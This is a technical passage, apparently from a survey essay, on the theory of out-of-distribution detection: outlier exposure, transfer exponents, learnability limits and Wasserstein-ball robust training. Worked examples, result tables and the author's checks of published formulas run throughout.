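| (0, 4) | 4.00 | 95% | 0.9% |
| (−1.66, 0) | 1.66 | 99.95% | 49.5% |

A detector trained on the outliers around (0, 4) would detect them as easily as the auxiliary-trained detector detects the auxiliary outliers. The auxiliary-trained detector misses 95% of them because it uses only the first coordinate, which has the same distribution for these outliers as for in-distribution data. Flagging every input more than 2.45 from (0, 0) would work better here and requires no auxiliary outliers. This rule also has a 5% false-alarm rate, and it misses about 4% of outliers centred 4 units away in any direction, compared with 0.9% for the auxiliary-trained detector in the direction of the auxiliary outliers.

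### The transfer exponent

Real detectors learn from finite samples, so they only approximate the best rule for the auxiliary outliers. Kalan and Kpotufe measure how much a small error on auxiliary outliers can cost in deployment. Let $M_A(h)$ and $M_O(h)$ be the missed-outlier rates of a detector $h$ on auxiliary and deployment outliers. Let $h_A$ be the detector in the chosen family that misses the fewest auxiliary outliers within the false-alarm limit. If several tie, $h_A$ is the one that misses the most deployment outliers. The outlier transfer exponent is a number $\kappa$ for which some constant $C$ satisfies

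$$\bigl[M_O(h) - M_O(h_A)\bigr]_+^{\kappa} \le C\,\bigl[M_A(h) - M_A(h_A)\bigr]_+$$

for every detector in the family whose false-alarm rate is within the limit or slightly above it. The subscript + means that negative values count as zero.

An example from Kalan and Kpotufe shows how the exponent affects transfer. Both kinds of outlier lie between 0 and 1, but deployment outliers are spread evenly while auxiliary outliers have density $\kappa x^{\kappa-1}$. In-distribution data follow a normal distribution with mean −1. Each detector flags inputs from some point $t$ up to 1, and $t = 0$ is the best choice for both kinds of outlier. A detector with a positive $t$ misses a share $t^{\kappa}$ of auxiliary outliers and a share $t$ of deployment outliers. If it misses 1% of auxiliary outliers, it misses 1% of deployment outliers when $\kappa = 1$, but 10% when $\kappa = 2$ and 32% when $\kappa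 = 4$ (author's own arithmetic). The gap grows because a larger $\kappa$ leaves fewer auxiliary outliers near 0, where examples matter most for setting $t$.

In this example, no finite $B$ exists for any $\kappa$ above 1, so the exponent gives a guarantee but the simple density-ratio bound does not. If a finite $B$ exists and $h_A$ misses no auxiliary outliers, the exponent is 1 with $C = B$ (author's own derivation).

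Kalan and Kpotufe then prove a limit that applies to every learning method. Suppose a developer has $n_A$ auxiliary outliers and $n_O$ labelled deployment outliers. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the detectors, which is the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. In the worst case, the missed-outlier rate exceeds the best possible one by at least a constant times

$$\min\left\{\Delta + \left(\frac{d}{n_A}\right)^{1/(2\kappa)},\ \left(\frac{d}{n_O}\right)^{1/2}\right\}.$$

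Here $\Delta$ is the excess that would remain with unlimited auxiliary data, because $h_A$ may not be the best detector for deployment outliers. For the outliers around (0, 4) in the two-dimensional example, $\Delta$ is 94 percentage points.

When $\Delta$ is zero, halving the first expression takes $4^{\kappa}$ times as many auxiliary outliers, which is 4 times as many for $\kappa = 1$ and 64 times for $\kappa = 3$. With $d = 10$ and constants ignored, 1,000 deployment outliers are equivalent to 1,000 auxiliary outliers if $\kappa = 1$, 100,000 if $\kappa = 2$ and 10 million if $\kappa = 3$ (author's arithmetic). Outlier exposure normally has no deployment outliers, so only the first expression applies. The developer then cannot estimate $\Delta$ or reduce it by collecting more data from the same source.

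With some labelled deployment outliers, a simple procedure matches this limit up to constants and logarithmic factors. It trains one detector on the auxiliary outliers and another on the deployment outliers, then compares them on the deployment sample. It keeps the auxiliary-trained detector unless that detector does worse by more than sampling error could explain. The procedure does not require the values of $\kappa$ or $\Delta$.

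### An algorithm that needs a few deployment outliers

Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe (2025) turned this theory into a three-step training method in *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection*. They replaced the count of errors with a smooth loss that a neural network can minimise, and proved an upper bound of the same form.

1. It trains a series of networks on a weighted sum of three losses, for deployment outliers, auxiliary outliers and in-distribution data. The weight on the auxiliary outliers ranges from 0 to 100. For each value, the algorithm adjusts the weight on in-distribution data until the false-alarm rate is close to the limit.
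2. It keeps the networks whose missed-outlier rate on the deployment sample is within $0.5/\sqrt{n_O}$ of the lowest. With 50 deployment outliers, that is a margin of 7 percentage points.
3. Among these, it selects the network that misses the fewest auxiliary outliers.

If the auxiliary outliers are informative, the last step uses them to choose between networks that the deployment sample is too small to distinguish. The margin in the second step limits how much uninformative outliers can worsen that choice. The theorem applies to the exact solution of an optimisation problem, but the algorithm only approximates that solution by trying a limited set of weights.

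Kalan and colleagues tested it with 50 deployment outliers and 2,500 auxiliary ones. In two tests, the task is to detect heavy rain at one group of locations using auxiliary data from neighbouring groups, and a third test pairs locations in the United States and Africa. In a loan test, the task is to identify borrowers who will fall seriously behind on repayments. The deployment outliers are those aged 36 or younger, and the auxiliary outliers are older. In the last test, both kinds of outlier come from the same 15-dimensional normal distribution. The table gives the percentage of outliers missed when false alarms are limited to 10% for the loans and 5% for the others.

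| Outliers used in training | Rain, first site | Rain, second site | Rain, US and Africa | Loans | Identical Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment only | 29 | 26 | 40 | 83 | 60 |
| Auxiliary only | 40 | 22 | 70 | 83 | 42 |
| Both, pooled | 39 | 22 | 72 | 84 | 42 |
| Better of the first two | 30 | 23 | 40 | 82 | 60 |
| Three-step algorithm | 26 | 18 | 37 | 57 | 45 |

The three-step algorithm has the lowest rate in four of the five tests and is close to the lowest in the fifth. Its advantage at the first rain site is no larger than the reported spread of the results, but its improvement on the loan data is far too large to dismiss. In the loan test, data from older borrowers is no use as a replacement for data from younger ones, but it helps considerably when the algorithm sets how much weight it gets.

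Choosing the better of two separately trained detectors fails on the identical Gaussians, where the chosen detector misses 60% of outliers and the auxiliary-trained one misses 42%. This is probably because the method compares the detectors on the same 50 deployment outliers used to train one of them, which makes that one look better than it is.

All this depends on having some labelled deployment outliers. In the test with the United States and Africa, a developer without the 50 examples from the deployment region would have used the auxiliary-trained detector, which misses 70%. Its performance on auxiliary outliers would not have revealed the problem.

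### When training outliers make detection worse

In the two-dimensional example, auxiliary outliers made the detector worse than one trained on in-distribution data alone. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) found the same effect in neural networks in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*. They define a detector's scoring bias as how far its detection rate falls below the highest rate that any model of its type could reach at a given false-alarm rate. Since nobody knows the best model, they use the relative scoring bias, the difference in detection rate between two detectors with the same false-alarm limit.

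Their clearest results use Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Tops are the in-distribution data, and each of the other nine classes is a separate set of test outliers. The baseline, Deep SVDD, learns from tops only and scores an image by its distance from a central point in the network's output space. Deep SAD is a version that also learns from labelled outliers, here 600 images of one other class. The table gives the percentage of outliers missed at a false-alarm rate of about 5%, converted from the paper's detection rates.

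| Test outliers | Tops only | Tops and shirts | Tops and sneakers | Tops, with shirts and sneakers in equal parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 91 | 29 | 89 | 31 |
| Pullovers | 87 | 10 | 87 | 10 |
| Coats | 86 | 8 | 87 | 9 |
| Dresses | 83 | 76 | 84 | 77 |
| Bags | 51 | 62 | 20 | 37 |
| Trousers | 68 | 93 | 69 | 95 |
| Boots | 8 | 71 | 0 | 5 |
| Sandals | 70 | 74 | 1 | 8 |
| Sneakers | 45 | 88 | 0 | 0 |

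Training on shirts lets the detector catch most pullovers and coats, which it had almost always missed, but it then misses 71% of boots, up from 8%. Training on sneakers helps with footwear and bags and barely changes the rest. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the training outliers resemble the in-distribution data. Shirts look a lot like tops, so separating them requires a large change to the scores, which affects other outliers unevenly.

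Distance from the training outliers explains only part of the pattern. By the paper's measure, dresses and bags are equally far from shirts, but after training on shirts the missed-outlier rate falls by 7 points for dresses and rises by 11 for bags. Trousers are closer to shirts than boots are, yet the detector misses more of them. Training on both shirts and sneakers reverses the increase in misses for boots but not for trousers.

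The same thing happened when the task was to detect misuse of a mobile network from radio signals. After training on one type of narrowband attack, Deep SAD caught at least 93% of attacks of both narrowband types, which the baseline had almost always missed. But it missed 50% of one type of wideband attack and 62% of another, while the baseline had missed 1% of each.

The size of the effect depends on the model. With autoencoders, which score an image by how badly they reconstruct it, training on shirts raised the missed-outlier rate for boots only from 2% to 10%. These experiments are also an unusually hard test, because the training outliers come from one or two narrow classes, whereas a broad collection such as Tiny Images covers far more of the ways outliers can differ from normal data.

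Ye and colleagues also work out how much validation data a developer needs to estimate the relative bias. To be within $\epsilon$ of the true value with probability $1-\delta$, the number grows as

$$\frac{1}{\beta^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta},$$

where $\beta$ is the share of outliers in the validation set. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, when a tenth of the validation set are outliers, one part of their full formula alone requires about 5 million examples. That is very cautious. With 10,000 examples, including 1,000 outliers, the standard error of a detection rate at a fixed threshold is already at most 1.6 points (author's own arithmetic).

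The rest of the formula appears to contain a mistake. It divides the Lipschitz constant of the outlier-score distribution by that of the in-distribution quantile function, which gives the score below which a chosen share of in-distribution data falls. The inequalities in the proof lead to the product of the two constants instead. The quotient cannot be right, because multiplying every score by ten would change it without affecting any detection rate (author's own check). The mistake does not affect the rate at which the error shrinks. In any case, the estimate describes only the kinds of outlier in the validation set, so a developer who had boots to test on would discover only the damage to boot detection.

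### What is learnable without knowing the outliers

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study learners that see only in-distribution data. The paper extends their 2022 conference paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, from average loss to AUROC. They consider a family of possible pairs, each with one in-distribution distribution and one outlier distribution. Detection is learnable if, as the training sample grows, a single algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector for every pair, at a rate guaranteed in advance.

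If the family contains every possible pair, detection is not learnable with any useful set of detectors. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same input can be either in-distribution data or an outlier. Suppose one ambiguous image makes up 20% of in-distribution data and 50% of outliers, and the detector handles everything else perfectly. If 10% of all inputs are outliers, accepting the image causes errors on 5% of inputs and flagging it causes errors on 18%. If half of all inputs are outliers, accepting it causes errors on 25% and flagging it causes errors on 10% (author's own example). The right decision depends on how common outliers are, which can't be determined from the training data.

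Fang and colleagues express this as the condition that, for every mixture of in-distribution data and outliers, the lowest achievable loss equals the weighted average of the lowest losses on each part alone. The ambiguous image violates this condition. A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on in-distribution data, and one that flags everything makes none on outliers. The weighted average is therefore zero, but no single detector achieves zero loss on the mixture.

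Fixing the false-alarm rate or using AUROC removes the dependence on how common outliers are, but the best ranking still depends on where they lie. In the two-dimensional example, outliers around (4, 0) and outliers around (0, 4) overlap with different parts of the in-distribution data, and no single ranking is best for both. Fang and colleagues prove that when the family contains every pair, detection is not learnable under AUROC either.

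Even if outliers never occur where in-distribution data do, detection is not learnable in general for a set of detectors with finite VC dimension, a condition that normally makes ordinary classification learnable. For fully connected networks, and for several common scores based on them, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this requirement, but a 32-by-32 colour photograph has about $10^{7398}$ possible versions (author's own arithmetic), so meeting it provides no practical reassurance.

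Other restrictions are more useful. If there are finitely many possible in-distribution distributions and inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when each of these distributions meets one condition. For any margin, however small, a single detector must come within that margin of the best result both on in-distribution data and on every outlier distribution that may accompany it. Detection is also learnable when a perfect detector exists, the set of detectors is limited in complexity, and an equal mixture of in-distribution data and outliers has a density between $1/b$ and $b$ throughout a region of finite size. The lower limit means that any part of the region without in-distribution data must contain outliers. The upper limit prevents outliers from concentrating in a tiny area that the detector gets wrong, much as $B$ does in the density-ratio bound.

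A minimum gap between in-distribution data and outliers also helps. Fang and colleagues show that detection is then learnable under suitable conditions, and they mention a nearest-neighbour method that achieves this. They warn that in some harder tasks, such as telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, the two may overlap, so detection may not be learnable.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, asked whether the negative results depend on guaranteeing the sample size in advance. They also considered a weaker goal, in which the algorithm can determine as it runs how much in-distribution data to draw. If the in-distribution and OOD data don't overlap but are otherwise unrestricted, even this weaker goal is impossible, whatever set of detectors the algorithm may use. It becomes possible if there is a minimum gap $\tau$ between the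 two, and if the in-distribution data also fit within a known diameter, a sample size fixed in advance is enough.

Their method accepts an input only if no pair consistent with the training sample could make it an outlier. With a minimum gap of $\tau$, that means accepting everything within $\tau$ of a training example (author's own derivation). The detector never misses an outlier, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the in-distribution region. But the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data.

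Garov and Chaudhuri's impossibility result also applies to outlier exposure if nothing connects the auxiliary outliers to the deployment outliers. Suppose an algorithm could use samples from one fixed $D_A$ to learn to detect every non-overlapping outlier distribution. A learner with only in-distribution data could then generate those samples itself, run the same algorithm and succeed, which the theorem rules out (author's own argument).

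## The worst case inside a Wasserstein ball

Robust training connects the two kinds of outlier by assuming that $D_O$ is within some chosen Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of $D_A$. All the distributions that meet this condition form the Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$, and the robust risk is the highest expected outlier loss over the ball:

$$R_\rho(w) = \sup_{D':\;W(D',D_A)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D'}\,\ell(x').$$

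If the mismatch is at most $\rho$, then $D_O$ is in the ball, so $R_O$ cannot exceed $R_\rho$. In *Learning to Augment Distributions*, Wang and colleagues replace $R_A$ with $R_\rho$ and train the network to minimise $R_I + \alpha R_\rho$. The Lipschitz bound applies to every distribution in the ball, so $R_\rho$ is at most $R_A + L\rho$, and often lower.

### A price on movement

The ball contains infinitely many distributions, so a direct search for the worst one is hopeless. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, reduced the problem to a search over a single number, $\gamma$. They had insurance and queueing models in mind, but the theorem covers the outlier loss as well:

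$$R_\rho = \inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\left\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A}\,\sup_{x'}\bigl[\ell(x') - \gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert\bigr]\right\}.$$

The worst case is the highest average loss an adversary could cause by moving the auxiliary outliers an average distance of at most $\rho$. The number $\gamma$ is a penalty per unit of distance. For each outlier $x$, the adversary picks the point $x'$ that maximizes the loss minus the penalty for moving there. The formula averages these maximum values over the auxiliary outliers, adds $\gamma\rho$, and uses the $\gamma$ that makes the total smallest.

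Half of the proof is short. Take any distribution $D'$ in the ball and the cheapest coupling $\pi$ of $D_A$ with $D'$, whose average distance is at most $\rho$. For any price $\gamma$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{D'}\,\ell(x') = \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\ell(x')-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert\bigr] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\lVert x-x'\rVert \le \mathbb{E}_{D_A}\sup_{x'}\bigl[\ell(x')-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert\bigr] + \gamma\rho.$$

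So the right-hand side of the dual formula is never below the robust risk. Proving that the two are equal is harder. Blanchet and Murthy prove it for every continuous loss with a finite average under $D_A$, and for many losses with jumps.

Their theorem also describes the worst distribution, when one exists. Mass moves only to points that maximise the expression in square brackets. If the optimal dual multiplier is above zero, the adversary uses the whole transport budget. If it is zero, the budget is large enough to move every outlier to where the loss is highest.

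If the penalty $\gamma$ per unit of distance is at least $L$, moving an outlier never raises its loss by more than the penalty, because the loss rises by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The largest penalized loss for each outlier is then $\ell(x)$, and at $\gamma = L$ the total is $R_A + L\rho$. The Lipschitz bound is therefore the dual formula evaluated at $\gamma = L$, and a smaller $\gamma$ may give a smaller total (author's own derivation).

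### A case solved by hand

In the earlier three-point example, the auxiliary outliers have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at positions 0, 1 and 3, where the loss is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The radius is 1.1, the actual mismatch in that example, and the adversary can place mass only at these three positions. The table evaluates the dual formula at five values of the dual variable (author's own example).

| Price $\gamma$ | Best value from 0 | Best value from 1 | Best value from 3 | Average | Budget value $1.1\gamma$ | Total |
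|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.480 | 0.220 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.375 | 0.275 | 0.65 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.350 | 0.330 | 0.68 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.350 | 0.440 | 0.79 |

The smallest dual total is 0.65. The adversary reaches it by moving the 0.5 at position 0 to position 1 and the 0.3 originally at position 1 to position 3. The transport cost is $0.5\times1 + 0.3\times2 = 1.1$, exactly the budget. Half of the outliers are now at position 1 and half at position 3, so the expected loss is $0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.9 = 0.65$. No distribution in the ball can have a higher expected loss, because the dual total is an upper limit. The robust risk is therefore 0.65, which lies between $R_O$ (0.64) and the Lipschitz bound (0.68).

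Some training methods fix the penalty on transport instead of the radius. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi introduced a well-known one, but Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) object in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* that the penalty it requires may be impractically large. A fixed penalty also does not show how large the ball is. In the three-point example, a penalty of 0.26 corresponds to a radius of 0.5, since the adversary moves only the outliers at position 0, and only as far as position 1. At a penalty of 0.24, it moves everything to position 3 and the radius is 2.1 (author's own calculation).

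### Why the order of the distance matters

The Wasserstein-1 distance limits the average distance moved, so the adversary can leave most outliers in place and move a few of them far. The Wasserstein-2 distance limits the root-mean-square distance, which penalizes long moves more heavily. The Wasserstein-infinity distance limits how far each outlier can move.

In the one-dimensional Gaussian example with an auxiliary mean of 3.5, the midpoint boundary is at 0.5. The loss is 1 for each missed outlier and 0 for each flagged one. Blanchet and Murthy show that the adversary moves the outliers closest to the accepted region into it until the average distance moved, taken over all outliers, reaches the radius of the ball. The worst-case missed-outlier rate is the share of auxiliary outliers within a distance $1/\gamma$ of that region, where $\gamma$ is the optimal multiplier on the radius constraint.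 The table gives the results for a radius of 0.3, with the tails cut off at three standard deviations as before (author's own calculation).

| Order of the distance | What must be at most 0.3 | Outliers pushed across the boundary | Longest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average distance | 13.6% | 2.45 |
| 2 | Root-mean-square distance | 2.6% | 2.04 |
| Infinity | Every distance | 0% | 0.30 |

The lowest auxiliary outlier is at 2, so the third adversary can move it no lower than 1.7. The first adversary uses the entire budget on the outliers below 2.95.

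For the Wasserstein-infinity ball, the robust risk needs no price:

$$R_\rho^{\infty} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A}\;\sup_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\rho}\ell(x').$$

This is adversarial training, in which the network learns from the most damaging small change to each example, here applied to outliers. Yi and colleagues use the same connection for ordinary classifiers, showing that a classifier whose loss barely changes within a distance $2r$ of each training example also does well on every distribution within Wasserstein-infinity distance $r$, up to sampling error. A Wasserstein-2 limit lets a few examples move well beyond $r$, so for that case they require stability within a distance $2r/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the average change in loss that they tolerate. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, this distance is ten times that in the Wasserstein-infinity case.

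A Wasserstein-1 adversary can also turn outliers into in-distribution images. Suppose that a ten-class network classifies some in-distribution images with probability 0.99, and that every auxiliary outlier is within 10 units of one of these images. The outlier loss on these images is at least 3.82. With a radius of 1, the adversary can turn a tenth of the outliers into copies of these images, so the robust risk is at least 0.38 however well the detector handles real outliers (author's own argument). Reducing this lower bound requires either lower confidence on in-distribution data or a smaller radius. A Wasserstein-infinity adversary with the same radius could not reach any of these images if they were all more than 1 unit from every outlier.

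The dual formula must penalize the same quantity that the ball limits. In *W-DOE*, Wang and colleagues define a Wasserstein-1 ball but subtract $\gamma$ times the squared distance in the dual. By Blanchet and Murthy's theorem, that expression is the dual for a different ball, in which the average squared distance is at most $\rho$. In the Gaussian example with $\rho = 0.3$, the worst case in this second ball moves 7% of outliers across the boundary, compared with 13.6% in the Wasserstein-1 ball (author's own calculation).

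### Where the worst case puts the boundary

*W-DOE* returns to the Gaussian example to show the effect of robust training. Without this training, the boundary lies at the midpoint, 0.5, and misses half of the deployment outliers. Wang and colleagues infer, without a derivation, that robust training will move the boundary towards the in-distribution data by $\rho$, and they illustrate the shift with radii of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

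Their objective uses regret instead of risk. From the risk on each distribution in the ball, they subtract the lowest risk that any network could reach on it. This makes no difference if the family includes a network that always predicts the uniform distribution, because that network has zero outlier loss everywhere. Setting the last layer's weights and biases to zero produces such a network. In the simulation, a detector that flags everything also has zero outlier loss, so regret and robust risk are equal (author's own argument).

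The obvious calculations do not give a shift of exactly $\rho$. If every auxiliary outlier moved by $\rho$, their mean would be $3.5-\rho$ and the midpoint would move by only $\rho/2$. With a Wasserstein-infinity ball, every boundary between −1 and $2-\rho$ has zero robust error, so the boundary need not move.

The exact solution for the Wasserstein-1 ball is quite different, because minimising the robust objective pushes the boundary to −1, the edge of the in-distribution data, even when the radius is tiny but positive. Every boundary from −1 to 2 separates the training data perfectly, but the adversary must move outliers farther to get them past a lower boundary, so it can move fewer of them within its budget. At a radius of 0.3, the worst-case missed-outlier rate is 13.6% for a boundary at 0.5 and 8.3% for one at −1.

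The boundary can go slightly past the edge. Lowering it further increases false alarms at a rate equal to the in-distribution density at the boundary, and reduces the worst-case missed-outlier rate $m$ at a rate of $\gamma m$. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, the best boundary stays at −1 for radii up to about 0.1, then moves inwards to the point where the increase in false alarms equals the reduction in missed outliers. The table compares the three answers, with the share of deployment outliers missed in brackets (author's own calculation).

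| Radius | Boundary moved by $\rho/2$ | Boundary moved by $\rho$ | Exact Wasserstein-1 solution | False alarms at the exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.35 (38.2%) | 0.20 (27.4%) | −1.15 (0%) | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.20 (27.4%) | −0.10 (11.4%) | −1.25 (0%) | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 (18.3%) | −0.40 (3.5%) | −1.32 (0%) | 0.8% |

In this example, exact robust training does better than *W-DOE* suggests, but its guarantee is much weaker than its performance. The radius would have to be 3 to cover the deployment outliers, and at that radius the worst-case missed-outlier rate for a boundary at −1 is about 70%, while the actual rate is zero. Within that radius, the adversary can cause far more misses than it would by sliding the whole distribution to where the deployment outliers are.

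The exact solution also succeeds because the deployment outliers in the example lie directly between the auxiliary outliers and the in-distribution data. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the detector flags inputs whose first coordinate exceeds 1.645. For an auxiliary outlier at (4, 0), the nearest accepted point is 2.36 away, while the point (0, 4) is 5.66 away. An adversary who only wants the outlier accepted would move it to the nearest accepted point, so flagging the area around (0, 4) would leave the worst-case missed-outlier rate practically unchanged. Robust training therefore does not reward flagging outliers there, even when the ball is large enough to contain them (author's own argument).

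### Balls based on other measures

Wang and colleagues give two reasons in *Learning to Augment Distributions* for choosing the Wasserstein distance. They first object that a ball based on any f-divergence contains only distributions on the same set of inputs as the auxiliary sample. The f-divergences are a family of measures, including the KL divergence, that compare the densities of two distributions.

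Within a KL ball, an adversary can make some auxiliary outliers more common and others rarer, but cannot create new ones. In the Gaussian example, no auxiliary outlier is below 2, so the worst-case missed-outlier rate is zero for every boundary up to 2 and every radius. KL-robust training would therefore provide no reason to move the boundary. Blanchet and Murthy chose transport distances for much the same reason, noting that two models can produce the same samples with high probability and still have an infinite KL divergence.

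Reweighting does help when the deployment outliers are a rare kind of auxiliary outlier. In the earlier example, where 1% of auxiliary outliers have a loss of 2, the distribution containing only that 1% has a KL divergence of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ from $D_A$. A KL ball of that radius contains this distribution however far apart the two kinds of image are, but a Wasserstein ball must have a radius of almost the full distance between them to contain it (author's own calculation).

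The objection fails for total variation, which is also an f-divergence. The total variation between two distributions is the share of mass that has to move to turn one into the other, no matter how far it moves. With a ball of radius 0.05, the adversary can therefore put 5% of the outliers anywhere. For practically any detector that accepts some inputs, the worst-case missed-outlier rate is then 5 percentage points above the rate on auxiliary outliers, so this ball gives no reason to prefer one boundary in the gap over another either (author's own argument).

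Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of a class of smooth functions under the two distributions. A kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs, determines the class. An MMD ball can include distributions with new inputs, but Wang and colleagues argued in 2023 that nobody had provided an effective way to find the worst distribution in it. For a kernel whose values lie between 0 and 1, moving a share $s$ of the mass changes the MMD by at most $\sqrt{2}\,s$, however far the mass moves. A ball of radius 0.3 therefore lets an adversary put 21% of the outliers anywhere (author's own derivation), so MMD, like total variation, does little to limit how far a few outliers can move.

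### How large the radius must be

A developer has a finite sample of auxiliary outliers, and the ball used in training has its centre at that sample. Write $\hat D_A$ for the distribution that gives each auxiliary outlier in the sample the same probability. By the triangle inequality,

$$W(D_O,\hat D_A) \le W(D_O, D_A) + W(D_A,\hat D_A).$$

A radius equal to the right-hand side is enough for the ball to contain $D_O$. The second term is the sampling error, and it would remain even if the deployment outliers came from $D_A$ itself. Much of the work on Wasserstein balls deals with this term alone. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, for instance, look for a ball around a sample that contains the distribution the sample came from.

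For images, even this radius can be very large. Suppose the auxiliary outliers were pure noise, with each of the 3,072 colour values in a small image drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Turning $D_A$ into $\hat D_A$ means moving each possible noise image at least as far as the nearest image in the sample. Balls of radius 13 around 50,000 sample images fill a negligible part of the space, so the sampling error is at least 13, and it is still at least 13 with a billion images (author's own calculation). In the earlier example, guaranteeing at most 5% missed outliers allowed a mismatch of only 0.15 on the same scale.

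Photographs vary in far fewer ways than noise does. If they vary in about $k$ independent directions, the distance from a new photograph to the nearest of $m$ samples shrinks roughly in proportion to $m^{-1/k}$. With $k = 20$, halving that distance takes about a million times as many auxiliary outliers. The sampling error of the MMD is the error of an ordinary average, so it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ in any number of dimensions, and halving it takes four times as many outliers (author's own derivation).

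The theorem by Yi and colleagues has a similar weakness. Its sampling term for Wasserstein-infinity contains

$$\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2D/r^2+1}\log 2}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of input values and $D$ is the largest total difference between two inputs, summed over their values. For 32-by-32 colour images, $d$ is 3,072 and $D$ can be as high as 3,072. Even at $r = 1$, where every colour value may change to any other, the numerator is then about $6144^{6145}$, so no feasible number of images makes the bound informative (author's own arithmetic).

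Robust training can still work with a much smaller radius, because the robust risk measured on the sample can be accurate even if the ball does not contain $D_A$. Each network under consideration only needs to have a similar worst-case average loss on the sample and on $D_A$, and the bound for the trained detector relies on this similarity.

The developer can estimate sampling error by comparing two halves of the auxiliary set, but this does not measure the mismatch with deployment data. Blanchet and Murthy show that any coupling, even a poor one, gives a valid upper limit on the distance. If a developer expects the deployment outliers to be darker versions of the auxiliary photographs, pairing each photograph with its darkened copy gives a radius large enough to cover that change. The developer cannot do this for an unforeseen kind of outlier, because they have no examples to pair with the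 photographs.

Yi and colleagues warn that their bounds become uninformative when the radius is large enough to cover distant distributions, such as cartoons when the training images are photographs, because most pixels differ.

### Balls around both kinds of data

In outlier exposure, only the outlier distribution has a Wasserstein ball around it, but the in-distribution data in deployment may also differ from the training sample, for example after a change of camera. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing Using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets*, put Wasserstein-1 balls around the samples for both hypotheses and looked for the test with the lowest worst-case error rate. In outlier detection, the two hypotheses are that an input is in-distribution and that it is an outlier.

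Peter Huber introduced the idea of guarding against a set of distributions for each hypothesis in 1965, using sets based on total variation. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) describes his solution as a truncated likelihood ratio, which limits how much a single extreme observation can count. The solution relies on a least favourable pair, the two distributions, one from each set, that are hardest to tell apart. Such pairs are generally hard to find, and Gao and colleagues say that earlier work had found explicit ones only for one-dimensional data.

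Their detector is a function $\phi$ that accepts an input as in-distribution when $\phi(x)\ge0$. Counting errors leads to an intractable optimisation problem, so they replace the count with a convex function $h$ that never decreases, equals 1 at zero and tends to 0 for very negative values. The detector minimises

$$\sup_{P_1,\,P_2}\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{P_1}h(-\phi(x)) + \mathbb{E}_{P_2}h(\phi(x))\Bigr\},$$

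where $P_1$ and $P_2$ range over the in-distribution ball and the outlier ball. The first expected value is at least the false-alarm rate and the second is at least the missed-outlier rate.

To see how much the replacement can cost, suppose that some test keeps both worst-case error rates below $\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ less than one half. Turn it into a detector that equals $t$ where the test accepts and $-t$ where it flags. Each expected value is then at most $\varepsilon h(t) + (1-\varepsilon)h(-t)$, and the best choice of $t$ gives

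$$\psi(\varepsilon) = \min_t\bigl[\varepsilon h(t) + (1-\varepsilon)h(-t)\bigr].$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is 0.10 if $h$ is the hinge function $\max(t+1, 0)$ and 0.44 if it is the exponential function (author's arithmetic). The hinge gives the tightest result of the four functions Gao and colleagues consider.

Their theorem states that the sum of the two expected values is below $\psi(\varepsilon)$, but the argument above gives a bound of $2\psi(\varepsilon)$, and the factor of two is necessary. Suppose an input can take two values, in-distribution data take the first 95% of the time, outliers take the second 95% of the time, and both balls have radius zero. Classifying the first value as in-distribution and the second as an outlier gives error rates of 5%. The smallest possible sum with the hinge is 0.20, while $\psi(0.05)$ is 0.10 (author's own check). The missing factor does not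 affect the method.

To find the least favourable pair, Gao and colleagues work out where each adversary should move mass. Moving mass helps only if it ends up where the other distribution also has mass. For two inputs, one from each sample, the meeting points that minimise the total distance moved lie on the straight line between them, and moving mass all the way to the other sample's input is at least as good as stopping partway. So some least favourable pair puts all its mass on the inputs already in the two samples. This makes the problem a finite convex programme that uses only the distances between sample inputs and whose size does not depend on the dimension of the data.

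If the samples are one in-distribution input and one outlier 10 units apart, and each ball has a radius of 1, each adversary can move a tenth of its mass to the other input. Both worst-case error rates of the best test are then 10%. At a radius of 5, each adversary can move half its mass, so they can make the two distributions identical, and no test does better than a coin toss. The same is true in general once the two radii add up to the distance between the samples. In the Gaussian example with an auxiliary mean of 3.5, that distance is 6 and the deployment outliers are exactly halfway, so both balls would contain them at a radius of 3 (author's own examples).

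The programme grows with the number of sample inputs. For 50,000 of each kind, the two transport plans together have 10 billion entries (author's own arithmetic). The least favourable pair also assigns probabilities only to the sample inputs, so the developer needs another rule to score new inputs.

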